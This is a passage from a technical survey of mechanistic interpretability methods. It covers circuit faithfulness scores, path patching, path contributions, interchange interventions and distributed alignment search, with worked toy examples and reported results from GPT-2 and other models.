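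In a 2025 competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on this task, slightly above the 2.30 of the best baseline, exact edge patching. Another team used exact optimisation to choose the edges with the highest total score. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that this barely improved faithfulness over a simple greedy choice, which suggests that the edge scores themselves are the weak point.

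*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) had the leading entry in September 2026. Its method learns a ranking of edges by gradient descent. At each step, it samples a new circuit size and trains the ranking so that the top edges, up to that size, together preserve the behaviour. Its average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

If f were 1 at every circuit size, CPR would be about 1. A CPR of 5.6 requires circuits that favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out edges that work against it, so the high score doesn't mean that these circuits match the model especially well. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for this, and for giving too much weight to large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the method's circuits at the node level and found that most of its lead in CPR came from this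 overshooting. Their own method did better on CMD. CPR is suitable for finding edges that promote a behaviour, but testing a claim about how the model produces that behaviour requires something like CMD.

### How much the score depends on the test

Even a score near 1 holds only for the ablation that produced it. The original circuit for the indirect object task is the best-known example. Its discoverers described it as a set of edges but tested it by mean-ablating nodes, and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's token positions. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation or ablated at every position, and some combinations scored below 0%. Results also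 varied widely between prompts, so a good average partly reflected overshoots and undershoots that cancelled out.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges. They don't think there is one right replacement value, because the value helps define the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every sequence. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, so their search methods, which used resampling, seemed to fail. With the edge removed from the reference circuit, all three methods that Miller and colleagues tested found the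 circuit perfectly.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing Python documentation, found by swapping in values from counterfactual prompts. Under mean ablation, accuracy fell to zero for the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) favours mean ablation because swapping in counterfactual values made good scores easier to get but produced less complete circuits.

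Faithfulness scores don't always rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, also gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four search methods, including ACDC and attribution patching, the circuit that matched the model's answers less often got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test on edited versions of the hand-made circuit for comparing years, the rate was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation.

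The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure how often a circuit gave the model's answer. Some disagreement is also natural, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a near-tie wrong. But they have evidence that the ablation causes some of the disagreement. The edges in a circuit receive unusual inputs once everything around them has changed. They restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, and this corrected the ranking in 96.

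### Where a route divides

Even with a perfect test, some claims about routes cannot be written as sets of edges. Suppose A and E both feed B, which adds their values and sends the sum to C and D. C and D each pass the sum to the output, which adds the two values. A researcher wants to claim that A's signal matters when it continues from B to C but not from B to D.

Suppose A is 1 and E is 10 on the reference input, while A is 2 and E is 20 on the counterfactual input. On the reference input, B is 11 and the output is 22. To test the claim, the researcher wants A's new value to reach the output only through C, so that C gets 12, D gets 11 and the output is 23. Replacing the value on the edge from A to B sends 12 to both C and D, which makes the output 24. Replacing the value on the edge from B to C sends C the counterfactual value of B, which is 22. That value also includes the change in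 E, so the output is 33.

No combination of edges gives 23 in this network, because C and D get the same value from B unless the researcher replaces one of their inputs, and the replacement always includes E's change as well as A's. Arad and colleagues point out that, in general, patching an edge affects every path that shares it.

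## Claims that influence runs only along certain paths

The previous section ended with an example in which no set of edges could send A's new value to C without also sending it to D. A researcher can send it to C alone by giving C and D separate copies of B. One copy adds A's new value, 2, to E's old value, 10, and sends 12 to C. The other adds the two old values and sends 11 to D. The output is then 23, as the claim required. This changes only the path from A through B and C to the output.

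Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this idea into a general test called path patching. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter for a behaviour, and the test checks whether the behaviour persists when the information on all other paths comes from a different input.

### Path patching step by step

The researcher begins by treeifying the graph. This means copying every component that has more than one receiver, along with everything that feeds it, until each path has its own copy of the input. The toy network from the first section computes

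f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Its treeified version is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The layers are the same as before, but each of the four paths now has its own copy of x. If all four copies have the same value, the output is the network's normal output.

Next, the researcher gives the reference input to the copies on important paths and the counterfactual input to the rest. Suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. Then only the path through both layers is unimportant, and its copy is x₃. If the reference input is 3 and the counterfactual input is 1, the result is f₁(2 + 3) + 6 + 3 = 9.

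The last step is to compare this with the normal output, which is 13. The hypothesis predicted no change, so it fails on this pair of inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise many such comparisons in two averages. G(x) is the network's normal output, G_H(x_r, x_c) is the output of the patched network on a reference input x_r and a counterfactual input x_c, and δ measures how different two outputs are:

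average unexplained effect (AUE) = average of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

average total effect (ATE) = average of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

If the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally common, the hypothesis about f₁ is off by 4 on one and by 2 on the other, so the AUE is 3. Replacing the whole input changes the output by 10 in both cases, so the proportion explained is 70%. This score might look respectable even though the hypothesis excludes a connection that the network clearly has.

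A hypothesis scores 100% if it includes every path as important and 0% if it includes none. Scores can fall below 0% because the effects of two paths can nearly cancel, and replacing only one of those paths may then change the output more than replacing the whole input does.

The score also depends on the measure. Researchers often compare the loss on the right answer instead of the whole output distribution, so paths that only move probability between wrong answers count as unimportant. If the model is usually right and very confident, feeding it a different input produces a very large loss. The ATE is then so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

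All the unimportant paths get the same counterfactual input, partly because networks often spread a job over several similar components. If three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs, a single counterfactual input gives an average that the network could produce, while three different inputs would give one that later layers may never have encountered.

This choice also means that a set of paths can be unimportant even when the individual paths in it are not. Suppose that on the tested inputs f₀ gives roughly −x, so that x + f₀(x) is always close to zero. Replacing the input on either path alone changes the sum, but replacing it on both does not. Finding that a set of paths is unimportant therefore doesn't show that each path in it is unimportant. The cancellation may also fail on inputs outside the tested distribution.

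The name "path patching" also covers weaker methods. Barez and colleagues use it for replacing the value on a single edge. *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit search, describes it as replacing the outputs of individual components such as heads. Geiger and colleagues describe a version from the original study of the indirect object task, which has a sender and one or more receivers. The researcher changes the sender, holds some other components at their reference values, and records what the receivers compute. A second run on the reference input sets the receivers to these recorded values and recomputes everything after them. This changes every path that runs from the sender to a receiver without passing through a frozen component, and then on from the receiver by any route. Readers who see "path patching" cited as support for a claim about a path should check which method the researchers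 used.

### Nodes, edges and paths as a hierarchy

The idea of intervening on paths comes from statistics. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, rank three kinds of intervention by how much they can express. A node intervention gives a variable one value for all its effects. An edge intervention can give the variable different values for different direct effects. A path intervention can give the variable a different value for each path that starts from it.

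Their example of an edge intervention is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, then switching someone to these cigarettes removes smoking's effect on the heart and leaves its other effects in place. Path interventions are for harder questions. In one example, an HIV drug has had disappointing results, and researchers want to know whether the drug works badly or patients failed to take it as prescribed. Answering this requires separating the paths through adherence from all the others, over several rounds of treatment.

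Path interventions include edge interventions, just as edge interventions include node interventions. A path intervention reduces to an edge intervention if all paths that start along the same edge get the same value.

In medicine, effects are harder to estimate further up this hierarchy. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen ask which effects are identified, meaning that researchers could work them out from enough observed data. Node interventions are identified under assumptions that an ideal randomised trial could check. Edge interventions that don't reduce to node interventions require stronger assumptions, which in general no experiment can check. Path interventions that don't reduce to edge interventions are not identified even under those stronger assumptions.

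A made-up example shows why. A drug may affect a hormone that acts on both the heart and the kidneys, and a patient recovers if both organs receive the same hormone level. In a randomised trial, half of the patients given the drug have a high level, and so do half of those not given it. Everyone recovers, because a patient's heart and kidneys always receive the same level. The trial data can't establish what would happen if the drug acted only through the heart, because they would be the same under two possibilities. If the drug has no effect on anyone's hormone level, everyone would still recover. If it turns every high level into a low one and every low level into a high one, nobody would recover, because the heart and kidneys would receive different levels.

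To choose between them, the researcher would need the same patient's hormone level both with and without the drug, but no patient can supply both. Statisticians call a variable like the hormone a "recanting witness" because it would have to take different values along different routes.

A researcher can get both values from a neural network by running it on the reference input and on the counterfactual input with the same weights. The researcher stores the results and sends each value wherever the hypothesis requires. Every function in the network is known, so the researcher doesn't have to infer anything from a population. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as units for which someone might construct such conflicting responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the output of their patched network is a deterministic version of what statisticians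 call a path-specific effect.

A computed path effect may not describe how the network normally operates. The patched network contains two versions of the same component, so later components may receive inconsistent signals, as they can under resample ablation. A hypothesis can fail partly because of this inconsistency.

### Counting what edges leave out

Stored values also let researchers test more claims with edge interventions in a network than they can with patients. Testing the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀ requires giving different inputs to two paths that both start along the edge from x to f₀. With patients, that would require a path intervention. In the toy network, the researcher can put f₀'s stored value, 2, on the edge from f₀ to f₁, which gives the same output of 9 as path patching did.

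With a third layer, this stops working for some claims. In a residual network, every layer adds its result to the stream, so a path can go through each layer or skip it. Three layers therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A hypothesis is a set of important paths, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible hypotheses.

Suppose direct edges run from the input to each of the three layers, from each layer to every later one, and from the input and every layer to the output. There are 10 edges, so a researcher can choose which ones to keep in 1,024 ways. A path stays on the reference input only if the researcher keeps all of its edges. Many choices leave the same paths intact, for instance because they differ only in an edge that leads nowhere. If each set of paths is counted once, 2 sets use no layer, 6 use exactly one, 30 use two and 122 use all three. A researcher could therefore write 160 of these sets of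 paths as sets of edges.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 4 | 8 |
| Sets of paths | 16 | 256 |
| Sets that edges can express | 16 | 160 |
| Sets that whole layers can express | 4 | 8 |

One of the 96 claims that need paths is that only the path through all three layers is unimportant. Each edge on that path is also on another path that the hypothesis keeps. For example, the edge from the first layer to the second is also on the path that goes through those two layers and skips the third.

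Suppose each of three layers doubles what it reads from the stream and adds the result back. The stream grows from x to 3x, 9x and 27x, and the path through all three layers contributes 8x. With 1 as the reference input and 0 as the counterfactual, path patching removes only this path's contribution, so the output falls from 27 to 19. Replacing the edge between the first two layers, or between the last two, gives 15 because it also removes another path that contributes 4. Replacing the first or last edge of the path gives 9. Replacing several of these edges can only remove more, so no set of them gives 19.

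This problem never arises with two layers, because the edge between them lies on only one path. A four-layer model has 65,536 sets of paths, but subsets of its 15 edges can express at most 32,768 of them. Most of the claims that edges can't express are uninteresting. The useful ones describe a component that sends information to several places, only some of which matters at each one.

### Refining the account of induction heads

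The main experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on induction, involves claims of this kind. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues had given a minimal explanation with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token just before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends from the second "N" to the position marked as following an "N" and copies the token there.

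Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour of two induction heads this explains in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads from their attention patterns. They then measured the loss on the actual next token, using the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. Replacing the input on every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and they defined this as 0% explained. All other paths kept the reference input throughout, so the percentages below describe only these two heads.

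| Hypothesis | What may reach the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The current token and the token to be copied, both directly, and the output of the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Positional | Each relevant token, also through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Also the last few tokens, for matching longer patterns | 55.2% |
| Final | Also the token to be copied, as a reason for head 1.5 to attend to it | 73.5% |

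The minimal hypothesis has three parts, for the queries, keys and values of the induction heads. The parts explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together, because the effects that each part leaves unexplained accumulate.

Several first-layer heads attend partly to the token at their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added these paths, which raised the score to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries. For keys, they added the same kind of path but dropped all tokens earlier than the previous one, and the score rose only from 53.5% to 55.8%. They concluded that the earlier tokens must be useful. One first-layer head does attend to several recent tokens, which would allow the model to match a sequence of tokens instead of just one. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

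This second refinement has to be stated in terms of paths, even though the model has only two layers, because the input is split into tokens. Suppose a researcher wants the previous token, but not the one before it, to reach an induction head's key through head 0.0. Removing the edge from that earlier token to head 0.0 would also cut paths that the hypothesis keeps through other second-layer heads, and removing the edge from head 0.0 to the key would also block the previous token.

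The last refinement came from looking at single predictions. In a text about jazz, "Newport Folk" appears first and "Newport Jazz" later. After the second "Newport", the intact model uses induction to predict "Folk", so the patched model, which is worse at induction, does better on "Jazz". But the patched model does worse on repeated names such as "Newport". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior, which they call parroting, that raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, especially ones that tend to repeat. In line with this, the long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46% on uncommon tokens that had occurred before.

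Adding any path tends to raise the score, so the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger where a specific hypothesis predicted which paths would help, as with the values and queries. Even so, over a quarter of the effect remained unexplained in a model far simpler than any in commercial use. Path patching tests only which paths matter, so the "parroting" interpretation rests largely on attention patterns.

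Later work also found components beyond those in the minimal explanation. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes two five-layer transformers that solve a two-step version of the induction task. A search that removed units one at a time kept the four units that the textbook account requires and a few "aiding" units that raised accuracy further. Together, these units seem to form a slightly redundant ensemble that uses several paths through the residual stream at once.

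### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redundancy like this is a problem for path patching. If five identical paths vote on the output, as in the earlier example, a hypothesis that names only three of them has an average unexplained effect of exactly zero. Naming all five also gives zero, so researchers who prefer the shorter explanation will choose three. The claim that influence runs only along these three paths passes on every pair of inputs, even though the other two contribute equally.

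Reversing the test doesn't expose the fourth path either. Replacing the input on the three named paths can flip the result, while replacing it on the other two never does, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. To find the fourth path, the researcher has to replace the input on the first two paths, see that the result holds, and then replace it on the fourth as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes a related point about circuits of residual-stream edges and gives a theorem on when more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour.

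Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged. The AUE prevents this by taking the size of the error on each pair before averaging, but some researchers compare average losses instead. If a hypothesis raises the loss by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average loss doesn't change, although the AUE is 1.

Comparing average losses is riskier, but it can cancel out effects that researchers aren't studying. For example, a dataset might mix prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger with the same prompts asking which is smaller. A general tendency to name common animals helps on one version and hurts on the other, so it cancels out in the average, leaving the parts of the model that store facts about animals. But a real fault in the hypothesis could cancel in the same way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures without this problem, such as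 the average KL divergence, though a rare large error can still go unnoticed in those.

The number of paths doubles with each attention or MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, so it has 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million. Treating each of the 12 heads in a layer as a separate option raises this to about 10¹⁷, before counting separate token positions. Trying every path is therefore infeasible, let alone every set of paths. Testing one hypothesis is still practical, because a researcher can describe paths in groups, such as "everything through head 9.1", and compute shared values once. This is easier than in causal scrubbing, which generally uses more than two inputs per test.

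### Isolating single paths

Recent methods search for individual paths that matter instead of asking a researcher to propose them. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, whose title stands for Isolating Path Effects, avoid building the treeified graph. They follow the change in the signal along one path. If the path starts at a, continues through b and c, and f_b is what b computes from its normal input x_b, the changes are

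Δa = a's counterfactual output − a's normal output

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

and so on to the output. At each step, only the next component on the path receives the change. In the toy network with inputs 3 and 1, the change in f₀ is 2 − 6 = −4. The change in f₁ is f₁(5) − f₁(9) = −4, and the output falls from 13 to 9, as it did with the treeified graph. To remove a path instead of replacing its input, the researcher sets Δa to minus a's normal output.

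Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output. They extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold, because they assume that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. Cancellation can violate this assumption. If two strong routes into a component cancel, the partial path from that component to the output may have almost no effect, and the search will drop both routes.

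On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-made circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On the MIB benchmark, the counterfactual version scored about as well as exact edge patching on this task, with a CPR of 2.24 against 2.30 and a CMD (lower is better) of 0.02 for both. The version that removes paths without a counterfactual did much worse, with a CMD of 0.28. On Qwen-2.5, both versions did poorly, with CMDs of 0.57 and 0.58, compared with 0.72 for random edges and 0.01 for the best attribution method. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few edges for a model with many more layers.

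The benchmark is also a poor test of what paths add. To enter their paths, Brunello and colleagues had to convert them into edge scores by scoring each edge as the sum of the scores of the paths that use it. This discards the distinctions between paths that share edges.

A path's effect also depends on what the other paths carry, which testing one path at a time doesn't show. In the toy network, replacing the input on the path from x directly to f₁ lowers the output from 13 to 11. If the path through f₀ to f₁ already has the counterfactual input, f₁ is at zero and the same replacement changes nothing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that, in general, contributions computed from local slopes can be added up over paths, even when the paths share edges, but the effects of ablations can't, because an ablation changes what the remaining components compute.

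Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use slopes to divide a change in the output exactly among all paths. They move the input gradually from the counterfactual to the reference. At each point they multiply the slopes along the path's edges, and they add up the results:

contribution of a path = ∫ (product of the slopes along the path) × (rate of change of the input) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

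In the toy network, f₁ has a slope of 0 for the first third of the way from 1 to 3 and a slope of 1 after that. The path through both layers therefore contributes 2/3 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.67.

| Path | Effect of replacing it alone | Complete Path Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 2 | 2 |
| Through f₀ only | 4 | 4 |
| Through f₁ only | 2 | 1.33 |
| Through f₀ and f₁ | 4 | 2.67 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 |

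The outputs differ by 10, so the contributions add up correctly and the single replacements overcount. The contributions also help with the voting problem. If the vote has a smooth threshold, each of the five identical voters gets a fifth of the total, because their slopes are identical. A hypothesis that names three of them therefore visibly accounts for only 60%.

A contribution is still a different quantity from the effect of an intervention. One can instead average a path's patching effect over every combination of other paths that might already be patched, which gives the path's Shapley value. Liu and colleagues report that contributions and Shapley values agree in their small example, but in the toy network here, the two paths through f₁ have Shapley values of 1 and 3 and contributions of 1.33 and 2.67.

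The method has revealed a good deal of cancellation between paths. Liu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. One first-layer neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but added almost nothing to the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths included strong positive and strong negative ones that nearly cancelled. These were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect, so the neuron had strong influence along individual paths even though its total effect was small. The pattern stayed much the same whether the counterfactual was a black, grey, white or average image.

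Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths by computing an upper limit on the contribution of all paths that share a beginning, and always extending the beginning with the highest limit. Because the limit holds however much the paths cancel, the search can't miss a strong path the way Brunello and colleagues' search can. It ran on a laptop for a network with 12 layers and about 10²⁸ paths.

The strongest paths may still carry only a small part of the total influence. *RIFT* (2026) scores each input token by its single best route through the attention layers, arguing that scores that count every route are misleading because there are so many. This method may predict well which tokens have the most influence, but it can't show that influence runs *only* along the best route, because that depends on the combined effect of all the weaker routes.

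## Claims that a component carries a particular quantity, tested by interchange interventions

Researchers use interchange interventions to test claims about what a site carries, such as "this site carries the sum of two numbers". Path patching tests only which routes matter.

As in earlier patching experiments, the researcher sets a component to its value on a counterfactual input. Here the researcher also predicts the resulting output, by making the same swap in a high-level model, which is a small algorithm with named variables.

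### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A researcher thinks the network first stores x + y at some site and then adds z. On the reference input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. On the counterfactual input (4, 5, 6), the site should hold 9. Copying the site's contents from the counterfactual run into the reference run should therefore give 9 + 3 = 12, and any other output refutes the claim.

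An output of 12 is only weak support, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a site that carried any two of the three numbers would also give 12. The counterfactual (5, 9, 4) is more informative:

| What the site carries | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 10 |
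| y | 9 | 13 |
| z | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

A localization test asks only whether the output changes, so it can't tell the last seven rows apart.

An output of 17 doesn't show whether the site holds only the sum of x and y or holds the two numbers separately, with a later component adding them. Swapping the whole site gives 17 in either case, because a separate x and y would both be replaced. To find out which is true, the researcher can look for a part of the site that carries x alone. Swapping that part should give 10. If the site holds only the sum, no part of it will pass this test on all pairs of inputs.

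A common alternative is a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A successful interchange intervention is evidence that the network does use the information.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

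Real networks rarely match a high-level model on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the output matches the prediction / all swaps

If every input serves as its own counterfactual, IIA is just the share of inputs on which the high-level model and the network agree, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their later work on causal abstraction.

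A site that does nothing can still have a fairly high IIA, because some swaps insert the value that was already there. In the adding network, two random inputs have the same x + y 6.7% of the time, so an idle site scores 6.7%. For a yes-or-no variable that is true half the time, an idle site scores 50%. A reported IIA of 60% could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the variable. Researchers can bring an idle site's score down to zero by using only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the normal one.

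Developers can also train a network to have a high IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a 2021 method that trains a network to respond to swaps as a chosen high-level model does. The developer decides in advance where the network should carry a quantity, instead of searching for it after training.

### Distributed alignment search

In most networks the researcher does have to search, and the quantity may not sit in any neuron or group of neurons by itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 rather than 0). It has two neurons:

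h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ carries p. With (0, 1) as the reference input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, swapping p should change the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

The guess was wrong only about where to look. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals p. Swapping along this direction sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". In general, a swap along a direction v of length 1 is

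new activation = reference activation + (v · counterfactual activation − v · reference activation) v

where the dot product v · a measures how far the activation a extends along v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It keeps the network's weights fixed, rotates the activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to each high-level variable. It then swaps the assigned coordinates between inputs, compares the outputs with the high-level model's predictions, and improves the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher measures IIA on held-out input pairs.

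Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%. The researchers could not split these subspaces into parts for the individual objects, so the network had computed the relations. DAS also reached 100% in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. A subspace in that model seemed to carry whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split this subspace into a part for each word, so it carried the two words rather than the relation between them.

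In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied DAS to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that some heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second, which the name movers use to avoid that name. Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for a single direction that carries this position in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token. They paired prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with versions that reverse the order of the first two names. If the direction carries the position, swapping its value between the paired prompts should make the model avoid the wrong position and answer "John", which it almost never does otherwise. They tested the direction on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

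| What they swapped | Answers that switched | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 54.8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 74.8% | 140.7% |
| Direction that most affects the name movers' attention | 45.1% | 111.5% |
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | 0.0% | −8% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 4.2% | 46.7% |

The right-hand column measures the difference between the two names' scores. A fall of 100% removes the average preference, and a larger fall reverses it.

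Swapping only the DAS direction in the stream worked better than swapping the whole stream, so the rest of the difference between the two prompts must work somewhat against the switch. Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence for the direction, which helps address the suspicion this result might raise. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

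The original DAS requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns this number together with the rotation. Further changes to DAS in 2025 and 2026 responded to a problem that Makelov and colleagues had found in the MLP.

### The subspace illusion

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, yet swapping one direction inside it nearly halved that preference. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with a network that simply returns its input x:

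h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

We now swap along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, with 1 as the reference input and 5 as the counterfactual. The swap raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the counterfactual output for any two inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100% for carrying x. But it works by activating h₂, which is otherwise inactive on every input.

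Such directions can easily exist in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in these dimensions, its effect on the model's preference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar check on the direction in the residual stream lowered the share of switched answers only from 74.8% to 63.1%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which contain no learned information about names. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating a feature.

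In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common but reject the term "illusion". They think a quantity can be spread over directions that later layers partly ignore, and that finding such a direction is an ordinary discovery about the network. They argue that the test for illusions would also reject h₃, the direction everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the part of h₃ that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

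This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The vector gives the full 5 if it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the apparent failure. But the suspect direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the suspect one in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

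Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, and note that IIA reached about 85% in their own study of Alpaca, a larger language model. A fall in preference can be misleading, since going from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50% but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so one that reliably removes half of the preference is important. They also report illusory directions for facts, such as one that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might only insert the other answer.

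The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. A researcher who insisted on a high IIA would have discarded the MLP direction, so this case is weak evidence that DAS misleads careful users. But the toy network shows that a direction can have a perfect IIA even if the network doesn't normally use it.

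### Activations outside their normal range

Researchers have since studied how often swaps succeed in this way. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that several common interventions, including DAS, produce activations unlike those the network produces on its own. For example, if normal activations lie on or inside the unit circle, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it.

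Such a shift is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. It can also have effects that appear only in other contexts, so a test that covers few contexts may miss them. Grant and colleagues add a term to the Boundless DAS training objective that pulls each altered activation towards the average of normal activations with the same high-level values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. They caution that the term doesn't specifically target harmful shifts.

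Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can switch on when an intervention pushes later activations outside their normal range. They could turn the pathways off to see whether a successful swap depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the pathways when these pathways visibly pushed single neurons out of range. On a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. DAS uses gradient descent to find any direction that makes the swap succeed, and sometimes the easiest one to find used a planted pathway.

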